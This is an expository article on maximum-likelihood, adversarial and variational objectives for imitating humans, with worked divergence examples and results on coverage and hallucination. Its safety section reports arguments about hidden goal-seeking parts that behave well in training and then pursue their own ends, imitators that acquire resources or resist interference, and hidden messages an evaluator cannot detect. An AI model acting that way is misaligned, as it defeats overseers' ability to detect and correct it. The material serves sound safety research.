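# Likelihood, adversarial and variational objectives for training faithful imitators of humans

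## What a faithful imitator has to match, and three ways to train one

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting, usually a person. The trained model, or imitator, takes in a situation and produces a response, such as the next word of a letter, a turn of a steering wheel, or a reply to a customer. Its builders want that response to be one the person would have given. Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that many systems imitate people without being described as imitation learning. For example, object recognisers copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. Large language models also begin by learning to continue text that people wrote.

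A person does not always respond to the same situation in the same way, so an imitator has to match a distribution of responses. The human distribution, *p*, gives the probability of each possible response by the person in a situation, and the imitator distribution, *q*, gives the machine's probabilities for the same responses. Perfect fidelity means that *q* equals *p* everywhere. Real imitators fall short of that, and the training objective (the number that training raises or lowers) strongly affects how they fall short. Maximum likelihood raises the probability that the imitator assigns to what the person actually did. Adversarial training rewards the imitator for fooling a classifier trained to distinguish its responses from the person's. Variational training uses hidden variables and raises a computable lower bound on the likelihood.

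### The 2016 problem

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, described the problem in a research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system receives a question *x* in ordinary language and must return the sort of answer *y* that one particular person would give. It can learn from a large record of that person's earlier questions and answers. The researchers wanted an objective that a machine can measure and whose score rises as the imitation improves. They also wanted some statistical guarantee that the system will eventually give good answers robustly.

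Taylor and colleagues were motivated by safety. They thought it impossibly difficult to specify by hand a goal that a powerful machine could pursue without harm, and they saw similar difficulty in specifying a process for the machine to learn one. A familiar safeguard is to have the machine stop and consult its operator whenever its training leaves the right action unclear. They took that safeguard to its limit by making the operator's advice the goal, so that the machine would "do what a trusted human would have done" after some time to think. They argued that a system that optimised this correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the system's capabilities.

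For that claim they cited Christiano's (2015) essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which attributes the safety of its scheme to what each party is trying to do. A machine tries to pass for a person, an evaluator tries to tell them apart, and only the person chooses actions for their effects on the world. An evaluator clever enough to recognise a catastrophic action would also take it as a sign of the machine, because the person would be very unlikely to choose it. The machine therefore has nothing to gain from taking such an action.

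The agenda listed several difficulties. If the goal is formalized carelessly, the system might have an incentive to operate on the trusted human's brain to find out what they would have done. Imitating an engineer who is designing a new jet engine may also require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering directly.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) made some progress on guarantees in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which describes an imitator that keeps a set of candidate models of the person. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. Where the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the choice back to the person with the remaining probability. They proved that an event that would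 have been unlikely with the person in charge has a bounded probability under the imitator, and that requests for help become rare. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with fussy clients, the imitator began with about half a million candidates and asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. The proof assumes that one of the candidates models the person exactly, which is not assured for a neural network trained on someone's letters.

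### The dispute over safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a faithful imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person, and training pushes imitators to be hard to distinguish. The argument is good for situations covered by the records of human behaviour. Those records cannot show what a person would do with total control, because nobody has ever had it, so the conclusion is better supported for an imitator that never acquires powers people lack.

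David Krueger's January 2019 blog post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a reason for worry. People plan, so a flexible model that copies their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but it will not get that process exactly right. If the person plans over a limited stretch of time and the imitator learns a version without the limit, the result might be a planner with aims of its own and with reasons to acquire resources or resist interference. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He allowed that small mistakes in the copy may be harmless, and that designers might restrict the model so that it cannot plan this way.

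Cohen and Hutter take the worry to be that a learner may settle on "do this optimally" because it is a shorter description than "do this as a human would". They reply that the learner has to fit the whole record, and a model that copies people in most contexts but plans optimally in a few is more complicated than one that copies people throughout. And if optimal planning includes taking over the world as a precaution, no human action on record looks like it. The reply is weaker where the record includes no occasion on which an unlimited planner would have acted differently from the person, and Krueger's example depends on such cases.

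They answer five other arguments in the same paper. Three of these imagine something inside or behind the imitator that takes control of its output:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction needs a part that decides where to direct attention, and that this part would see the use of seizing resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part's choices have only ever affected a computation inside the machine. A view of its own influence that stops there is simpler and fits everything it has met.
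- Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 a network with a goal-seeking part that behaves well in training so as to survive unchanged, then pursues its own ends in use. The reply is that such a part contributes nothing during training except its approval of an imitation computed elsewhere in the network. A constant could do that job, and training should wear the part away. Cohen and Hutter put less weight on this reply than on their others, because it depends on the network's architecture.
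- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to explain its data as a broadcast by distant intelligent beings, who could then slip in well-timed errors. Cohen and Hutter find a simpler explanation in the same family, one that draws the data from the same range of worlds and leaves the beings out.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means contains that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a routine that returns a plan has not carried it out. The sixth argument comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator concludes that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author of such a tale could not write a plan that works, so a faithful imitation of that author could not either.

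*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question, whether a text imitator playing an AI behaves the way people have written that AIs behave. The researchers trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then had the models, in the role of an AI assistant, choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in written scenarios. Models trained on ordinary web text chose misbehaviour 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories and articles about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. In scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still reduced misbehaviour a great deal. Branwen's premise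 therefore has more support than Cohen and Hutter allow. Their main reply still holds, because choosing between two written options is very different from producing a plan that works.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a concern that gets worse as the imitation gets better. People have goals, protect themselves and sometimes lie, and an accurate copy will do the same. A language model also learns from a vast number of people, so a prompt may call up a persona that nobody would trust. Training on human data doesn't limit the machine to human ability, since it can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, work faster and run in many copies. Much of this is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument, which is only about extinction. The concern also applies to models that imitate everyone on the internet, whereas the 2016 agenda proposed to imitate one trusted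 person.

Many deployed systems are not pure imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the leading language models as systems trained for reward and kept statistically close to a predictive model. They show that this constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent.

Christiano himself found a flaw in the safety argument that does not depend on a hidden planner. In *Against mimicry*, he wrote that the attraction of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. A robot trained to match the person as often as possible will therefore knock the pile over every time.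 This matches the person on 5% of trials, whereas stacking slowly and well, though useful, matches on none because the person never does it. The safety argument assumes a perfect copy, which is not available here, so the robot's behaviour depends on which imperfect copy scores best on the training objective.

### Five ways to depart from the person

Whatever the objective, it is therefore useful to check an imitator for three kinds of error. It may add behaviour, responding in a way the person never would. It may omit behaviour, never giving a kind of response that the person gives occasionally. Or it may give all the same kinds of response as the person but with the wrong frequencies, like a simulated customer who complains twice as often as the real one. Anyone who knew *p* and *q* for a given situation could identify all three errors directly.

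Nobody knows them, and some differences between the imitator and the human cannot be detected by any observer available to the trainer. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an essay on the same question-and-answer problem, gives the example of a person who always produces photographs of cat drawings and an imitator whose photographs also contain hidden messages. A classifier that cannot find the messages cannot distinguish the imitator's photographs from the person's.

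Other errors appear only in situations that the imitator itself brings about. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, described this problem in text models, which are trained to continue only passages that people wrote but in use have to continue their own. Once such a model has written something unlikely, it tends to drift into what looks like random symbols. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a learned driver that slowly wanders out of its lane. An imitator can therefore be close to the person in every recorded situation and still produce a run of behaviour that the person never would.

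### Three objectives and three divergences

Maximum likelihood takes each recorded response and adjusts the imitator to give it more probability. On text this is next-token prediction: the imitator gives a probability to each token (a word or part of one) in light of everything before it, and training maximises the sum of the logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues treat it as a special case of behaviour cloning, which applies the same recipe to any recorded situations and actions, such as a driver's. With unlimited records, maximum likelihood minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

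$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The forward KL divergence is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the person's responses, where *p* is the probability the person gives a response and *q* is the probability the imitator gives it. It is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to anything the person does. It is connected with the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised learning (*Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*, 2026), so many systems already train on it.

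Adversarial training, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, needs no probability for the recorded response. A second network, the discriminator, looks at responses from both sources and estimates the chance that each came from the person. The two networks train in alternation, one to tell the sources apart and the other to fool it. The best possible discriminator reports *p*/(*p* + *q*) for each response. Against that discriminator, Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the imitator is minimising a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

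$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats *p* and *q* alike and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Because it stays finite even when the distributions don't overlap, *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) prefers it to a KL divergence, which can be infinite. Real discriminators are imperfect, and the 2016 agenda warned that a discriminator able to judge grammar but not content would teach only grammar.

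Variational training suits responses that depend on an unrecorded latent variable, such as a plan or a train of thought. To calculate an answer's probability exactly, the trainer would have to add up its probability under every plan that might have led to it, and there are usually far too many plans. Instead, a second network guesses which plans probably lay behind each recorded answer. The trainer uses these guesses to compute the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-likelihood, and training raises this bound. Kingma and Welling described the best-known version, the variational autoencoder, in 2013. The 2016 agenda called it particularly promising but cautioned that it can imitate people efficiently only by "reversible" algorithms.

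The remaining divergence is the reverse KL, which swaps the roles of person and imitator:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The average now runs over the imitator's responses, and it is infinite if the imitator does anything the person never does. Huszár proposed this quantity as an idealised measure of how natural a machine's output looks, since someone who knows the person well and inspects samples will notice a response the person would not give. He did not recommend training on it directly, because the trainer knows *p* only through a finite set of examples.

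### Two imitators of one person

All of these divergences are zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, a flexible enough imitator and perfect optimisation, the choice of divergence would not matter. A small example shows how they differ when the match is imperfect.

A person answers a certain request directly 70% of the time, asks a question back 25% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. Imitator A never refuses, but it answers and asks questions in the same ratio as the person. Imitator B does something 5% of the time that the person never does, and otherwise responds in the same proportions as the person.

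| | Person | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 70% | 73.7% | 66.5% |
| Asks a question | 25% | 26.3% | 23.75% |
| Refuses | 5% | 0% | 4.75% |
| Does what the person never does | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | infinite | 0.051 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.051 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

B gives every response in the person's repertoire 0.95 times its proper probability, so each log ratio in the forward KL is log(1/0.95), or 0.051, and so is their average. The alien act never enters the sum, because the person never performs it. For A, the forward KL is infinite, because the refusal term divides 0.05 by zero. The reverse KL swaps these results, giving 0.051 for A, whose missing refusals contribute nothing, and infinity for B, because of its extra act. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.018 for both imitators. Its two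 halves are 0.010 and 0.025 for A, and the same values in the opposite order for B. Shown equal numbers of responses from the person and from either imitator, even a perfect discriminator would name the source correctly only 52.5% of the time.

The infinite divergences depend on probabilities being exactly zero. If A refused once in a million responses, its forward KL would drop to 0.49 nats. If it refused 0.8% of the time, having lost five refusals in six, it would score 0.051, the same as B. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, guarantees diversity with a general inequality that bounds the error in any response's probability by the square root of half the divergence. At 0.051 nats that allows an error of 16 percentage points, so it doesn't stop a behaviour that makes up 5% of the total from disappearing. B's reverse KL is infinite only if the person *never* performs the act, which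 no finite record can establish.

The divergences penalize wrong frequencies even less. An imitator that answers directly 60% of the time, asks a question 35% and refuses 5% has a forward KL of 0.024, a reverse KL of 0.025 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.006. Both KLs are lower than even the finite KLs of A and B, although 10% of its responses would have to change to match the human frequencies, compared with 5% for each of A and B.

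Despite the tie on Jensen–Shannon, adversarial training could favour A's kind of error in practice. Huszár found that when the imitator is too simple to match the person, minimising Jensen–Shannon behaves more like minimising the reverse KL, which would favour that error.

The goal in the 2016 agenda was a score that rises as the imitation improves. Forward KL ranks B above A, reverse KL does the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon does not separate them, so someone has to decide which error is worse before "better" can be defined. For a company that wants simulated users to test how its product handles refusals, A is useless and B is acceptable. If the imitator will act on the person's behalf with access to their bank account, B's extra 5% is the more worrying error.

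## Training by maximum likelihood, and the behaviour it adds

Maximum likelihood penalizes imitator B only lightly for its extra act but imitator A heavily for its missing refusals, because of how the training loss is summed.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response *y* to a situation *x* is a product of predictions, one for each token:

$$q(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

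The training loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the network assigns to the tokens the person wrote. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that this sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole document, so predicting one token at a time makes no statistical difference. It can still matter computationally, because some tokens are much harder to predict than they were to write.

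The average loss over everything the person might write is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The first part, the entropy *H*(*p*), measures how unpredictable the person is. It does not depend on the imitator, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

### What omissions and additions cost

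If the person does something with probability *a* and the imitator does it with probability *b*, that behaviour contributes *a* log(*a*/*b*) to the forward KL. The contribution grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. For a person who refuses 5% of the time, each tenfold cut in the imitator's refusal rate adds 0.115 nats.

Additions work differently. The calculation that gave imitator B a forward KL of 0.051 nats applies to any imitator that spends a fraction *e* of its probability on things the person never does and divides the rest in the person's own proportions:

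$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{1}{1-e}=-\log(1-e)$$

For small *e*, this is very nearly *e*. The formula doesn't depend on what the added behaviour is, so a catastrophic act with a probability of one in a million adds a penalty of about a millionth of a nat per response, exactly as much as a harmless verbal tic of the same frequency. Over a million recorded responses, the total penalty is about one nat, the same as for giving a single token a probability of 37%. An imitator that responds a million times a day would commit the act about once a day.

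Christiano's safety argument relied on an evaluator who would recognise a catastrophic act as the machine's. Maximum-likelihood training has no such evaluator, because the imitator only assigns probabilities to the person's responses and never produces its own for anyone to check.

An imitator too simple to match the person has to make some error, and this difference in penalty determines which error it makes. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several separate clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit spread out to reach every data point and put a lot of probability on regions with no data.

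The same thing can happen with a driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Suppose the steering values cluster around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. It steers between −0.7 and 0.7, towards the obstacle, 51% of the time, whereas the driver does so about 0.1% of the time. A more flexible model would avoid this particular mistake, but the penalties that led to it would be the same.

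### An imitator that produces noise 99% of the time

Theis and colleagues also give a much more extreme example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good imitator *g* and a source of pure noise *n*. For each response, use *g* with probability 1% and *n* with probability 99%. Since the noise term cannot be negative,

$$\log\big[0.01\,g(y)+0.99\,n(y)\big]\;\ge\;\log g(y)-\log 100$$

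The mixture therefore loses at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, however long the response is. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats for images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

The mixture scores well because it is tested on continuing text that the person wrote. Suppose the noise picks evenly among 50,000 tokens and the good imitator gives each of the person's tokens a probability of 5%. Each human token is then 2,500 times as likely under the good imitator as under the noise. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of noise. After one human token they are 25 to 1 in favour of the good imitator, and after two they are about 63,000 to 1. The mixture incurs nearly all of its 4.61-nat penalty on the first token and from then on predicts about as well as *g*. But when it generates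 its own text, the first token is usually noise, and the same updating of the odds leads it to continue with noise. This is an extreme case of exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and running on the imitator's own text.

Theis and colleagues show that the mixture would still be good at filling in missing pixels or classifying images, because, given a real image, it puts nearly all its weight on the good component. When they replace the noise with stored training images, the samples look perfect 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Convincing samples are therefore poor evidence of a high likelihood, and vice versa.

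The example depends on a single choice between *g* and *n* at the start of a long response. If noise replaced the good imitator independently at each token, the penalty could approach 4.61 nats *per token*, and any trainer would notice. A penalty of 4.61 nats would also stand out on short responses, because the choice between answering, asking and refusing in the earlier example has an entropy of only 0.75 nats. Likelihood can hide an error that the imitator commits to once and then carries through consistently, such as writing an entire letter in someone else's character. Good training would remove such an error, since doing so improves the score. But a trainer whose model is still a few nats short of the optimum cannot tell from the score whether this error is the reason.

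### A score with no known zero

A trainer would also need to know how far the model still is from the person it imitates. The trainer can measure only the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the person's entropy *H*(*p*) and the forward KL, and nobody knows a person's entropy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that forward KL is therefore impossible to estimate in general, although the cross-entropy is an upper bound on it. They make an exception for imitating another neural network whose probabilities are available.

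Suppose an imitator has a test loss of 2.00 nats per token. If the person's entropy is also 2.00, the imitation is perfect. If it is 1.90, the forward KL over a 1,000-token reply is 100 nats, more than twenty times that of a model that produces noise in 99% of its replies and imitates the person perfectly in the rest. The test loss is the same in both cases, so, as *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* observes, it is hard to tell when such a model is doing badly in an absolute sense, for instance when it fails at puzzles the person always solves.

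Comparing the losses of two imitators is safer than interpreting one loss alone. When both are scored on the same held-out responses, the entropy cancels, and the difference in loss estimates the difference in forward KL. A developer can therefore tell which of two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) has the lower forward KL, but not whether either is a good imitator.

### Coverage

Forward KL is an average, so it also conceals how the shortfall is distributed. A model might be slightly wrong about everything, or right about most things and nearly incapable of a few. Chen and colleagues therefore look at the tail of the same quantity, which they call the coverage profile:

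$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the person's responses that the imitator gives at least *N* times less often than the person does, so a low value is good, despite the name. Chen and colleagues study it because developers often draw *N* responses from a model and keep the best, and they prove that this works well only if the coverage profile is small.

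A low forward KL guarantees reasonable coverage, by the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\log N-1+1/N}$$

The imitator that had lost five refusals in six had a forward KL of about 0.051 nats. With *N* = 6, the bound allows at most 5.3% of the person's responses to be too rare by a factor of six, and the true figure is 5%. The bound is useless on long text because at 100 nats it rules nothing out until *N* reaches about 10<sup>44</sup>, which is more samples than anyone can draw.

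Maximum likelihood does better than this bound suggests, and Chen and colleagues explain why with the simplest case, a person who either does or doesn't do one rare thing. If the person does it on average once in 1,000 occasions, there is a 37% chance that a record of 1,000 occasions contains no instance. In that case the maximum-likelihood imitator gives the act zero probability, and its forward KL is infinite. But only 0.1% of the person's behaviour is missing, so the coverage profile is at most 0.001. With a much longer record, the imitator will very probably do the act at least half as often as the person does.

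The example also qualifies the claim that training heavily penalises omissions. The unlimited penalty applies only to omitting behaviour that is in the record. Training does not penalise an imitator for leaving out something the person would have done but did not do while being recorded.

Chen and colleagues generalise the case into a theorem. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly, the maximum-likelihood solution has a coverage bound that doesn't depend explicitly on the length of the response, and part of the bound shrinks as *N* grows. They also trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to find routes through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Consistent with the theorem, coverage stayed about the same as the routes got longer, while the forward KL at the end of training grew in proportion to route length.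 Under misspecification, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the source exactly, the coverage guarantee is weaker and in general depends on how close, in KL, the best available setting comes.

A second graph task shows that forward KL can improve while coverage gets worse. The model had to copy an expert's route through a layered graph, in which two layers offered a choice between an odd and an even node. The expert chose the node whose parity matched the layer's number on 90% of the graphs, and the other node on the remaining 10%. The graph contained information about which rule applied, but in a form too complicated for the model to learn during fine-tuning. Forward KL fell throughout the 50,000 training steps. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model achieved its later gains in KL by neglecting the rarer rule.

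Lowering the forward KL can worsen coverage. A model that cannot tell the graphs apart and follows each rule half the time has a forward KL of 0.69 nats and produces each of the expert's routes at least half as often as the expert does. If it moves to 90% and 10%, its forward KL falls to 0.33 nats, but it produces a tenth of the expert's routes only one-tenth as often as the expert does. The first model is better for someone who can draw several routes and check them, and the second for someone who wants the expert's overall frequencies. I would not call the second model's worse coverage a failure of imitation.

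Coverage does not measure added behaviour. If the good component of the noise mixture matched the person exactly, no human response would be more than 100 times too rare, so the coverage profile would be zero for every *N* above 100. Someone who drew 500 responses and could reliably pick out the human ones would find at least one 99% of the time, but acting on the first response would mean acting on noise 99% of the time.

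### Why good predictors assert falsehoods

One kind of added behaviour comes from predicting well. Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch, and where. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact. Good and Turing's classical estimate puts the probability that the next document will contain a fact missing from the training documents close to the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other. A model that matches its source must assign about that much probability to new claims of this kind. The training documents give no way to tell which new claims are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the new claims the model generates are false.

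If half the lunches in a person's letters are each mentioned in only one letter, an imitator that mentions unfamiliar lunches as often as the person does will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

The formal result concerns calibrated models. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. With at least 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala show, the rate of false statements is at least

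$$\text{share of one-off facts}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents. The result requires unseen statements to be, on average, equally likely to be true. It therefore doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and it gives no reason to expect invented titles for articles that the record cites many times.

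Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold, and test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of false statements is then at least

$$2\times(\text{classifier's error rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

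where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, is a mild measure of miscalibration: the gap between how often the source and the model produce statements above the threshold. Where the facts have no pattern, the classifier can do little better than guess about the ones it has not seen, and the bound is high.

Maximum likelihood training keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is still one. They show that, at a factor of one, the loss changes with the factor at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small change to the factor in one direction lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change has not finished training. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training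 data, a model that has had only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem also subtracts a sampling term, which is still 0.12 for a million examples, so the bound is useful only with a very large training set or a great many facts that appear once.

Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for models at this stage. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none. But it would imitate people poorly, because people know their own birthdays, and replying "I don't know" when asked for yours is as strange as giving the wrong date.

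Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model that still says anything new can't avoid falsehoods just by giving up calibration. Under similar assumptions, any probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data makes some falsehoods very likely, and more data alone does not remove them. The result applies unusually directly to imitation because their framework has no independent notion of truth. It defines a "fact" as anything the source might produce and a "hallucination" as anything the source never would, which is the error imitator B makes. The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, since a person's next sentence is usually new but far more predictable than that assumption implies.

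Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films, and false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of one-off facts went from none to all. A rate of 50% is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose as well. They then fine-tuned language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating some examples. For one small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may keep returning to the repeated facts. If so, an imitator would be more truthful but less like the person, who wouldn't repeat the same few facts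 so often.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, seem to hold the opposite view, since they classify confident falsehoods as a *failure* of calibration. Much of the disagreement is over what "calibration" means. For false statements, Hu and colleagues compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, while Kalai and Vempala compare how often a statement appears in the model's output with how often it appears in the source. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can name each date with the right frequency and still be miscalibrated in Hu and colleagues' sense if it states the date without hedging. An imitator is likely to do this because the people it learned from knew the date and had no need to hedge.

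*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies the trade-off between producing invalid statements and failing to produce the full range of valid ones. Its results suggest that negative examples, which are statements marked as invalid, can help a model avoid both problems, but records of human behaviour contain only positive examples.

### Lower temperatures, shorter tails and different losses

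Developers commonly deal with added behaviour after training, by changing how they sample. They can lower the temperature *t*, which replaces each probability *q* with one proportional to *q*<sup>1/*t*</sup>. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. They can also exclude the least likely tokens altogether. In 2020 Holtzman and colleagues blamed much incoherent machine text on the long tail of improbable tokens, and proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

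These methods are good at removing errors that are spread thinly over many tokens. They can even get good text from the noise mixture. If the most likely opening token has a 10% probability under the good imitator, it has about 0.1% under the mixture, fifty times the probability of a typical noise token. An imitator that always picks the most likely token will therefore produce good text from the first token onward.

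They are much worse at telling a rare human response from an equally rare inhuman one. Treating each kind of response from imitator B as a single token gives these results:

| | B as trained | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus, 90% | Nucleus, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 66.5% | 87.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% |
| Asks a question | 23.75% | 11.2% | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| Refuses | 4.75% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
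| Does what the person never does | 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 5.2% |

Halving the temperature makes the alien act ten times less likely and also reduces refusals. Nucleus sampling at 90% makes B identical to imitator A, while sampling at 95% keeps the alien act but removes the refusals.

Truncation excludes more of a person's writing as responses get longer. If it rules out 1% of the tokens a person would choose, independently at each step, the imitator could produce only about one in 23,000 of that person's 1,000-token letters. Most of the excluded letters may have close substitutes that say the same thing, so a reader might not notice. But the truncated imitator has an infinite forward KL, so its developers can no longer use likelihood to judge it.

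Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe this trade-off using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the imitator's responses that the person might have given, and recall is the share of the person's responses that the imitator might give. A has a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%, and B has the reverse. Verine and colleagues find that lowering the temperature can raise precision, but that raising it often fails to raise recall. In most contexts, only a few of the many thousands of possible tokens are permissible in the language, but a network gives all of them at least a little probability. A higher temperature raises the probability of impermissible tokens along with that of the permissible tokens the network had underweighted. In the simplified case that Verine and colleagues analyse, recall typically rises to a peak as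 the temperature increases, then falls below where it started.

They therefore propose changing the loss so that the model first learns broad coverage, then gains precision from a lower temperature. They show that three earlier alternatives to the standard loss all favour precision. One of them, GOLD, weights each token by the square root of the probability that the model already gives it. For a single choice, training on this loss settles on frequencies proportional to the square of the person's, which is the same as sampling from a perfect imitator at a temperature of 0.5. If a person refuses 5% of the time and complies otherwise, the imitator would refuse about 0.28% of the time, even with unlimited data.

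Verine and colleagues modify these losses to favour recall instead. The new losses improved recall in most of their experiments, and some of the resulting models offered better trade-offs between precision and recall across temperatures than standard training did. That is useful for a writing assistant that needs variety, or for a program that generates many candidate solutions and tests them. It is less clearly useful for simulating a customer, because the simulated customer can complain too often or too rarely even when precision and recall are both high.

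## Training against a discriminator, and the differences it cannot detect

Maximum-likelihood training never evaluates the imitator's own responses, so it penalises added behaviour only lightly. Adversarial training does evaluate them, but it penalises only the errors that the discriminator can detect.

### The game

In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the imitator *G* is a network that turns random noise into a response. It and the discriminator *D* train on a single quantity, the value of the game, in which *D*(*y*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *y* came from the person:

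$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the imitator to lower it. In each round, the trainer first improves *D* on a batch of the person's responses and an equal batch of the imitator's. The trainer then draws fresh noise and improves *G*, using the derivative of *D*'s output to find which small changes to a response would make it look more human. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single steps of each kind, because training the discriminator to completion every round would have been too slow and, on a finite record, would have made the discriminator overfit.

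The formula for the best discriminator, *p*/(*p* + *q*), comes from looking at one response at a time: it is the *D* that maximises the response's contribution to the value, *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*). Putting it back into the value of the game gives the constant and the Jensen–Shannon term:

$$\max_D V(D,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$$

A perfect imitation therefore has a value of −log 4, or −1.386, and the best discriminator against it outputs ½ for everything.

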